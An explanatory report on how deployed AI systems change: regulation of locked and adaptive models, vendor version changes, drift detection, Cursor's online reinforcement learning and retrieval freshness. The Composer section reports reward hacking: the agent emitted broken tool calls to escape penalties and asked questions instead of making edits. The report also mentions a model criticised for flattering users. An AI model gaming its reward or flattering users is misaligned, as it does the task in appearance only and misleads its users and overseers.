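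The FDA defined the usual terms in a 2019 discussion paper. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, such as continued training on new cases.

A locked model is frozen, so it can become stale as the hospital using it changes. Its maker can then train a replacement and release it as a new locked version. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that one-time validation does not suit AI because models, unlike conventional software, evolve as they meet new data, but this is true only of adaptive models.

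### Approval in advance

Makers of medical devices generally need a new submission to the FDA before they change a device significantly. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that they can avoid this for future updates described in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device when the maker first applies.

The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three main routes to market. One is for devices similar to those already on sale, one is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and one is for the riskiest devices. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, names the three parts a plan must have:

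- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will develop and test each change, including the results it must achieve before release.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring of the lungs) without surgery, has updated its product under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The maker also had to compare the two versions on subgroups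 of patients and show that the new one was non-inferior (not worse by more than a set margin).

This last test can be hard to pass with few patients. Suppose the margin is five percentage points, and the old and new versions disagree on 10% of patients who have the disease. If both detect the same share of 400 such patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±1.96 × √(0.10/400), or 3.1 points, so the new version passes. In a subgroup of 40 patients, the interval is about ±9.8 points, so the new version fails even if it detects the same share as the old one. Makers with small or slowly growing collections of cases may therefore get little use from a plan.

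### How many devices have a plan

The FDA had authorised fewer than 100 AI devices by 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change control plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA published its first final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

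The 16.7% is the share of devices with a plan, not the share that makers have retrained. A plan permits a maker to update a device, but the maker may never do so. Makers of the other 140 devices can still update them by applying for permission to make each significant change.

Neither count shows how many devices learn continuously after release, but the number is probably very small. In its 2019 paper, the FDA wrote that the AI devices it had authorised until then were typically locked. The surgeons' white paper recommends change control plans to companies whose software learns continuously, so these plans do not rule out continuous learning in principle. But each change must still meet the acceptance criteria before release, which requires testing on cases with known diagnoses. Makers can do such testing much more easily every few months than every few minutes.

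The FDA also wants makers to watch for changes around a device. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the agency's 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life discusses monitoring plans to detect drift. Monitoring matters most for locked devices, which cannot adjust by themselves.

### Banks and insurers

US bank supervisors loosened their advice in April 2026. Under the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced it and sets no interval. How often a bank should validate a model now depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, but an urgent business need can justify using it earlier with closer monitoring or tighter limits.

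The new guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative and agentic AI because it is changing quickly. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

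The guidance includes several remedies for a model that no longer performs as expected, and they change the model to very different degrees. Suppose a credit model converts scores into probabilities of default with the same formula as the simple spam filter, and people to whom it gives a 2% risk actually default 4% of the time. The bank could recalibrate the model by adding 0.71 to every score, which would turn 2% into 4% and keep all applicants in the same order. Redeveloping the model on newer data would change how some applicants rank. The bank could also leave the weights alone and apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output.

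*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that automation with "dynamic models" made up 2% of the firms' AI applications. "Dynamic" probably means that a model keeps updating in use. If so, the figure is close to the share of practitioners who reported continuous learning to DataTalks.Club, although that survey counted people rather than applications. The 2% may leave out dynamic models that only advise staff, because the question was about automated decisions.

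The survey covers retraining and tests for drift in less detail. Among firms using AI, 88% monitored measures such as accuracy and 72% monitored robustness and stability. Either type of monitoring could reveal a stale model, but the figures do not cover how often firms check or what they do next. Change management practices for data were in place at 87% of respondents, and most of these practices were not specific to AI. A third of applications came mostly from outside suppliers, which may decide when those models change. The Bank and the Authority have since run a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), so the 2024 figures may no longer describe current practice.

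Internal checks can slow firms down even where no regulator has to approve a model. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), a digest of the same discussions, reports that cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were holding up AI deployment. If a firm puts every retrained version through the same process as a new model, its updates will be slow too.

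US states regulate insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The association's 2023 model bulletin, which many states have adopted, tells insurers assessing their predictive models to consider drift, meaning the decline in performance that follows a change in the data. The bulletin does not specify how often insurers should test for drift or retrain their models.

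### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has explicit rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. High-risk systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance, but not software that detects financial fraud. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it or putting it into use.

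Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

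Suppose a lender documents that its credit model will retrain every month on the same types of input, and that each version must reach a minimum accuracy and keep differences in results between men and women within set limits. A new version that meets these requirements needs no new assessment. If the lender adds applicants' phone locations as an input, the model probably needs a new assessment, because the lender did not plan the change and the new data could introduce bias. Using the model to screen job applicants would also require a new assessment, even with the same weights, because the purpose would be different.

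This arrangement resembles the FDA's change control plans but can involve less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews a maker's plan before the device goes on sale. For credit scoring, the AI Act lets the provider perform the conformity assessment itself, so a lender that builds its own model can set its own limits without prior outside approval.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to reduce feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. A lender sees repayments only from applicants it accepted, so if its model wrongly rejects one group, the lender will collect little evidence of the mistake. Advertising models have the same problem, but it does much more harm to a person who cannot get a mortgage.

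None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since July 2026, delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date for the uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards and guidelines they need to comply.

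The EU AI Act's transition rules could discourage companies from redesigning older systems. Under Article 111, most systems already on the market when the Act's requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act's preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification, so routine retraining would probably not end the exemption, but a major redesign might.

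### Weighing locked models against planned updates

Locking a model has clear benefits when a mistake can seriously harm someone. Doctors use the same version that the maker tested. If a patient receives a wrong diagnosis, investigators can run the same scan through the same weights to see what the software did, which would be hard with a model that learns continuously.

Approval costs can make models older by lengthening the best interval between updates. In the previous section's example, retraining cost $2,000, the daily loss grew by $10 each day, and the best interval was 20 days. If each update also needs a regulatory submission that raises its cost to $200,000, the best interval becomes √(2 × 200,000/10) = 200 days, which is ten times as long for a hundred times the cost. If the review takes 90 days, each new model is 90 days out of date when it goes live, which adds $900 to the loss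 on every day of use.

In medicine, much of that loss falls on patients and is hard to express in dollars. Medical models can become outdated over a few years, as the UK models of heart-surgery risk did, so leaving a locked model in place is not always the cautious choice. A hospital can, however, switch off a locked model that has become unreliable, as one did with a sepsis alert in 2020.

A change control plan removes much of the delay because the maker can release several updates after a single regulatory review. The maker has to predict which updates it will need and how it will test them. A narrow plan is easier to review but covers fewer situations. If a lung-scan model's plan covers only images from new types of scanner, its maker can update the model quickly when hospitals buy new scanners. A new disease that changes how lungs look on a scan could fall outside the plan, and the maker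 might then need a new submission when doctors most need the update.

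## Do language models learn from their users?

The language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT can appear to learn from its users in three ways. It can use what a person wrote earlier in the same conversation, its maker can train a later version on stored conversations, or its weights can change while it serves users, as they do in some advertising systems. Every chatbot adapts within a conversation, and the largest companies may train later versions on many of their users' chats. Language models whose weights change every few hours in response to users are rare, and the clearest public example comes from Cursor, a code editor.

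### Adapting within a conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize a report, finds the summary too formal and asks for plainer words. The chatbot's software sends the model the whole exchange, including the complaint, and the model writes a plainer summary without any change to its weights. If the user opens a new chat the next day and no memory feature has stored the preference, the model will probably write formally again.

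OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* confirms that ChatGPT answers questions with the weights it already has. The model also chooses words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. If a user repeats a question the next day and gets a better answer, the improvement may be due to chance.

### Training later versions on conversations

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations unless they opt out. This training happens separately from the chats, after OpenAI has stored the conversations and removed some of the personal information. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans.

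Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, adopted a similar rule in 2025. Until then, it trained on a consumer's chats only if the person opted in. Under the new terms, it may do so unless the person opts out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) also extended storage to five years for people who allow training, compared with 30 days for those who do not. The main control for Google's chatbot, Gemini, is a setting called Keep Activity (Google, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*).

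| Company | When it may train on a consumer's chats | Ways to keep chats out | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By default | Opt out, or use a temporary chat | Excluded by default |
| Anthropic | Unless the user turns the setting off | Turn the setting off, or delete the chat | Excluded |
| Google | When Keep Activity is on | Turn Keep Activity off, or use a temporary chat | Separate terms may apply |

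Each company makes exceptions to its opt-out. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google may use up to 24 hours of earlier chats when a user sends feedback. Anthropic may use conversations that its safety software flags, for example to train models that detect harmful content.

These policies set out what the companies may do with conversations, but not how many conversations end up in a given model or how long that takes. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that turning off the model improvement setting keeps a person's chats out of future training runs, but not out of runs already started or models already trained. If a run starts in May and the user opts out in June, chats from April may still be used to train that run's model. The rule implies that Anthropic trains in separate runs,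 which fits periodic retraining better than learning during each chat.

Human reviewers also affect what later versions learn. Google's reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. A user's correction could therefore influence a future Gemini model, but only after someone has selected it, possibly rewritten it, and added it to a training set.

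### How often the models behind products change

New versions arrive much more often than they did a few years ago. OpenAI's *Changelog* records changes to its API, the interface other companies' software uses to access its models. The table lists OpenAI's main general-purpose releases from August 2025 to early September 2026.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
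| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The average gap between releases was 65 days. The pace then increased. Between 3 September and 26 October 2026, OpenAI released five general-purpose models, counting smaller and cheaper ones. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol.

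Whether a customer's product changes with each release depends on the model name its software uses. A dated name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to one snapshot, a saved version that should stay the same. An alias is a name that the vendor can point at a newer snapshot. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" follows the model in ChatGPT. It appeared on 5 May 2026 and moved to a newer model on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A program that used the alias from early May would have run on five different models by October without any change to its code. OpenAI announces these moves and recommends other models for production use.

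*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine companies with their own APIs document changes to their models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, and five documented how to keep a product on one snapshot. Only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" has stayed the same since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions.

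The researchers also tried to match each company's safety tests to the model it serves. Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders enough information to verify that the tested model was the one answering their requests. Customers therefore have to trust that the model offered under a given name is the one that was tested, although the lack of information does not show that the companies had swapped their models.

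A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers who send images to repeat their tests. It had made a similar but smaller fix to GPT-5.4 in March. By contrast, when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February, it said the weights had not changed.

A customer who uses a dated model name gets a frozen model, but only until the vendor retires it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in its API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will last until 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, although its list shows only three months for GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* describes a movement among users to keep GPT-4o, a model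 that one critic considered unsafe because it flattered its users.

When a model is retired, the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it shut down too. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. After that, most customers who want an OpenAI model to behave differently will have to change its input or switch to another model.

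### Measuring the changes

The best-known study of changes between versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4 answered correctly 84% of the time in March and 51% in June. GPT-3.5 did much better in June than in March.

The drop shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but it is weaker evidence that the model lost a mathematical ability. Accuracy fell partly because the June version responded less to prompts asking it to reason step by step, and a differently worded prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. A change in the model's default answer to a yes-or-no question could also look like a large loss of skill, since a model that always answers "not prime" scores 50% if half the test numbers are prime.

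*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the broader criticism that neither the 2023 study nor several later ones state how small a change they could have detected. A model's answers vary, so two tests of the same version can give different results. Chen and colleagues measured this variation and found that answers from the same version differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. GPT-4's fall of 33 percentage points is far larger, so random variation is unlikely to explain it.

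Small changes are harder to interpret. Kaplan gives the example of a model whose rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each rate comes from 1,000 independent answers, the difference is 0.5 points, with a standard error of

√((0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991)/1,000) ≈ 0.36 points.

The difference is only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. A study would need about 2,000 answers from each version for a difference of this size to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

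Newer studies have found both large and small changes. *SpiralBench*, which tests how chatbots behave in long conversations with vulnerable or deluded users, was run on GPT-5 shortly after the model's release in August 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared those results with results from its own tests under the same API name in early October.

In August, GPT-5 showed negative behaviours such as flattery about ten times as often as positive ones such as disagreeing with the user. In October, the positive behaviours were more common by a similar factor. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests the two rounds of testing were comparable. OpenAI's changelog lists no update to GPT-5 between those dates, so either a change went unlisted or some of the reversal came from differences in the tests.

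*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found much smaller changes. The study had several chatbots score political actions repeatedly and measured the average gap between a model's scores on different days. After 25 days, the gap was 0.46 to 0.62 points for Gemini and three configurations of Claude. The gaps between those models and others on the same day were larger, at 0.67 to 0.88 points. The tests took place in the weeks before the November 2026 US elections, which may have increased the drift, so the gaps don't cleanly measure changes in the models' weights.

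### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can watch for changes more cheaply than by repeating long tests. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. They repeat this several times, average the log probability of each token, and compare the averages with earlier ones:

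S = (1/n) × Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|,

where n is the number of different tokens, and ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. The numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because computers group requests differently and run them on different hardware. The researchers therefore shuffle the answers between the two periods many times and calculate S for each shuffle. If the real S is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the model or something around it has probably changed.

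In tests on small models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A provider can replace such a model with a compressed copy or run it on new software, and the method cannot distinguish these changes from further training. The results are good evidence that services change, but not that their models are learning.

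This kind of monitoring is also becoming harder with some models. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not support them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. The method searches for inputs whose answers shift noticeably after a tiny change to the model, then sends them repeatedly. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of this kind.

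A test that uses only one configuration can still miss a change in the weights. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers still looked normal at a harmful share of 75%, and the change became visible only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore expose a change from an earlier retraining.

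### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor is a code editor whose maker updates language models several times a day using programmers' reactions. One of its models, Tab, suggests what a programmer might do next, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. By late 2025, the model was handling over 400 million requests a day, and programmers' reactions gave the company a large supply of free labels for training.

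Unwanted suggestions interrupt programmers, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. A simple solution is a second model that predicts whether the programmer will accept a suggestion and hides those unlikely to be accepted. A 2022 analysis found that GitHub Copilot, a competitor to Cursor, used such a filter, with 11 inputs and a threshold of 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, because Tab already had a detailed internal representation of the code that a small separate filter could not use.

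They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, showing it gives an average reward of 0.15, which is better than showing nothing. At a 10% chance, the average reward is −0.15. The two options are equal at 25%. The designers can change this threshold by changing the rewards. With 0.90 for an accepted suggestion and −0.10 for a rejected one, showing a suggestion would be better whenever its chance of acceptance is above 10%. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

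The training method, policy gradient, estimates how to change the weights θ to increase the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s; θ)].

Here, s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π is the probability that the model takes that action. The weights change to make the action more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The average E covers actions chosen by the current model, so once an update changes the weights, the existing data describes the choices of an older model. To get fresh data, Cursor has to give the new model to users and see how they respond. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. This is slower than Yandex Music's ten-minute cycle but far faster than the usual release schedule for language models.

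The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject about 54 instead of 75.

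### From suggestions to an agent

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to complete programming tasks. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulation can copy the computer well but not the person giving the instructions, so real use provides better training data.

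Each cycle has four steps and takes about five hours:

1. The system collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and creates a new checkpoint.
3. The team runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
4. If it shows no significant decline, Cursor deploys it and begins collecting new data.

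Composer learns from live data, and its weights can change four or five times a day. Each release has to pass validation tests, and the weights stay fixed between releases.

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different groups of users different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest, but they were measured on real users, and many cycles of small gains could add up. The published figures have no error margins, so it is hard to judge how much the smaller ones might vary in another test.

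### How Composer gamed its reward

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the designers wanted. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the intended job. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions that an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a successful task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. Attempting it earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If Composer sends a broken tool call instead, Cursor discards the example and Composer avoids the penalty. Training therefore favoured broken calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. A broken call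 would then earn −1, which is worse than the average of −0.6 for attempting the task.

The other case was harder to recognise because Composer was asking clarifying questions, which a good programmer also does when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so a bad edit could lower it but a question to the user could not. Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. The reward never came to favour editing again, however rarely Composer edited, so its editing rate would have dropped sharply without a correction. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

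Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live training but harder to hide, because real users complain when a model does not do its job, whereas in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score. This is convincing for failures that users notice and report, but less so for gradual changes such as a model asking extra questions, which each user might find reasonable. A reward based on complaints also misses some failures, since a programmer who gives up and closes the editor sends no complaint.

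Longer tasks will change this training. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback less often. Cursor expects that feedback to be clearer, because the user judges a finished result. The company is also exploring versions for particular organisations. If it trains a separate model for each one, two customers using Composer on the same day could be using models with different weights.

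### How rare this is

Cursor's engineers described their approach as unusual, writing that most other providers of language models train on fixed data sets or labels from paid workers and release a named model every few months. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an October 2025 post by the developers of the RLinf training framework, called Cursor's Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a production service. That claim is too broad for machine learning in general, but it suggests how new the practice was for language models.

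RLinf's developers reproduced the method but did not have enough users to supply the rewards, so they used another language model as a judge to score code completions from 0 to 10. After training, a small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model about 20 times its size scored 6.5. This shows that the training works, but not that programmers would accept more suggestions, because a model can learn to produce completions that the judge scores highly but programmers would reject. The developers said they were preparing to test the system in real products.

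In 2026 there was still little public evidence of other companies updating language models this way. Some may do it without publishing, since user feedback is commercially valuable. But research papers from that year still treat frozen models as normal. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a deployed model as static, gaining nothing from its interactions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) states that effective methods for learning directly from users are still lacking.

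Both papers explain why chatbots are harder to train this way than Tab. A programmer who presses a key gives a clear label, whereas a chatbot user may reply "that's not what I meant" or simply leave. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* turns such replies into training data. Because a model can adapt within a conversation, the method compares its original answer with what it would have written had it already seen the user's reply, then trains it towards the improved version. Training on recorded conversations made models better at following instructions without weakening their other abilities. This result doesn't show whether the method would remain stable over months of live use, where feedback loops can arise.

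### Models that edit their own weights

Some researchers want to remove the separation between training and use. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a necessary step towards AI that keeps improving itself. In the paper's experiments, Qwen3.5 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, had access to those weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a tool for running code. It could test itself up to 20 times per session. The software blocked normal training methods, so the model had to work out each change to its weights by reasoning.

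In one session, the model found that many of its answers never finished. It compared its internal state during 20 finished answers with its state during 20 unfinished ones and calculated the direction u in which they differed. It then edited two matrices of weights in one layer using

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW,

where u has length 1. This weakens by 5% whatever the matrix writes in that direction and leaves the rest alone. If the matrix had added 10 units along u, it would now add 9.5. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

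In a second set of sessions, the software tested each edit on problems the model could not see before the model submitted it. In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted it in three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%, by changing one type of setting in many layers. Fewer answers reached the length limit afterwards, so the gain probably came largely from finishing answers rather than from new mathematical knowledge. In one example, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit.

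Smaller models from the same family did badly. The model with nine billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The four-billion version damaged itself in tests, then withdrew its changes. The smallest made no edit. The ability therefore seems to depend on size, but four models from one family are too few to show at what size it appears.

Each of these sessions started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) instead lets the edited model write the next edit, and keeps each change only if it passes a hidden comparison with the previous version. The improvement carried over to problems that were not used to choose the edits. Both studies are laboratory research on fixed sets of problems. Neither model was serving users, whose requests are more varied and rarely have one correct answer.

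Even with better methods, developers would still have some reason to keep deployed models frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A language model's reviews and test results, like those of a medical device, apply to one exact version. The paper proposes letting a model update its weights without altering the compressed file that its developers released, although users could still get answers that the earlier tests did not cover.

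## How does fresh retrieved information change answers?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a frozen language model new facts through its input. An answer may therefore combine year-old training data with a document edited this morning.

### From a document to an answer

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, describe the standard procedure. The first three steps happen in advance and the others happen for each question:

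1. Software splits the documents into short passages, called chunks.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system stores the lists in an index, a database that can find similar lists quickly.
4. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list too.
5. The system fetches the k chunks whose lists are closest to the question's.
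6. Software adds these chunks to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposites. The models in Google's *Embeddings* guide produce 3,072 numbers per text by default, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a shop assistant asks how long customers have to return goods, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The chunk on returns is (0.6, 0.8) and the chunk on staff parking is (−0.6, 0.8). All three lists have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products:

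- returns: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- parking: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The system fetches the chunk on returns.

A private index like this one contains documents the company has chosen, including confidential ones, but it is only as current as its last update. Live web search can find pages that nobody at the company has collected, but the company does not control the pages or their ranking, and search engines also keep stored copies that can be out of date.

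*LENS* (2026) tested what happens when a document collection doubles in size but the index stays the same. Systems that relied on the old index could not answer most questions about the new documents. Two systems that searched the raw documents could use the new ones immediately, and their accuracy changed by less than three percentage points.

A system that searches current documents can still give an outdated answer if its search also covers old versions. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine that covered old and new versions of Wikipedia articles. When it ignored dates, the top five results included an outdated page for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Favouring newer pages reduced the share of questions with an outdated page to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current page to 70%.

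### Retrieval and fine-tuning in use

Retrieval seems to be much more common than fine-tuning. In the 2025–2026 survey behind DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering & LLMs*, 71% of respondents used retrieval and 29% used fine-tuning. Respondents could choose both. The percentages are consistent with 34 respondents, so they probably represent 24 and 10 people.

The academic study *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference for leaving the weights alone. Of the 20 teams interviewed, all of which had built AI agents for real users, 14 used models without further training, five fine-tuned them on examples and one used reinforcement learning. Nine built elaborate workflows with retrieval, but the researchers did not count teams that used retrieval in simpler ways. In their separate survey, about 90% of 29 deployed systems read from databases, a broader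 category than document retrieval that could include looking up a customer's order.

Teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes. By contrast, a team can connect a document store to a new language model without rebuilding the store. Both samples are small, and neither is random, so the exact shares are uncertain.

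### How long an old answer can last

Nobody appears to have measured how often organisations refresh their indexes. DataTalks.Club asks which databases and embedding tools people use, but not how often they update the contents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found no recommended interval supported by evidence in research on coding agents. It suggests considering how fast the documents change, how long a rebuild takes and how much harm a stale answer could do.

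If an index refreshes every T hours and edits arrive at random times, an edit takes an average of T/2 + p hours to appear in the index, where p is the processing time in hours. With a daily refresh that takes three hours to process, the average delay is 12 + 3 = 15 hours.

Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 at 9:00 a.m. on Monday. The refresh starts at 2:00 a.m. on Tuesday and the new index goes live at 5:00 a.m. For 20 hours, including all of Monday's opening hours, the assistant still tells customers they have 30 days. An hourly refresh with ten minutes of processing would cut the average delay to 40 minutes. The shop could also update the index whenever someone saves a document, although it would still need regular checks for missed edits.

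A cache can make the delay longer. Some systems store their answers to respond faster to repeated questions. *PentaRAG* (2025) describes a design in which similar questions also receive the stored answer and skip retrieval. If the shop's assistant stores an answer at 4:55 on Tuesday and keeps it for a day, it could repeat the old policy until 4:55 on Wednesday, almost 44 hours after the change. The shop can avoid this by clearing the cache whenever the index changes.

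A refresh can also introduce errors. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* that repairing a polluted index took hours, but engineers restored service within minutes by redirecting questions to documents they knew to be safe. LinkedIn also keeps dated versions of its document store, so engineers can restore an earlier one or check what the agent could have read on a given day.

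### When only the documents change

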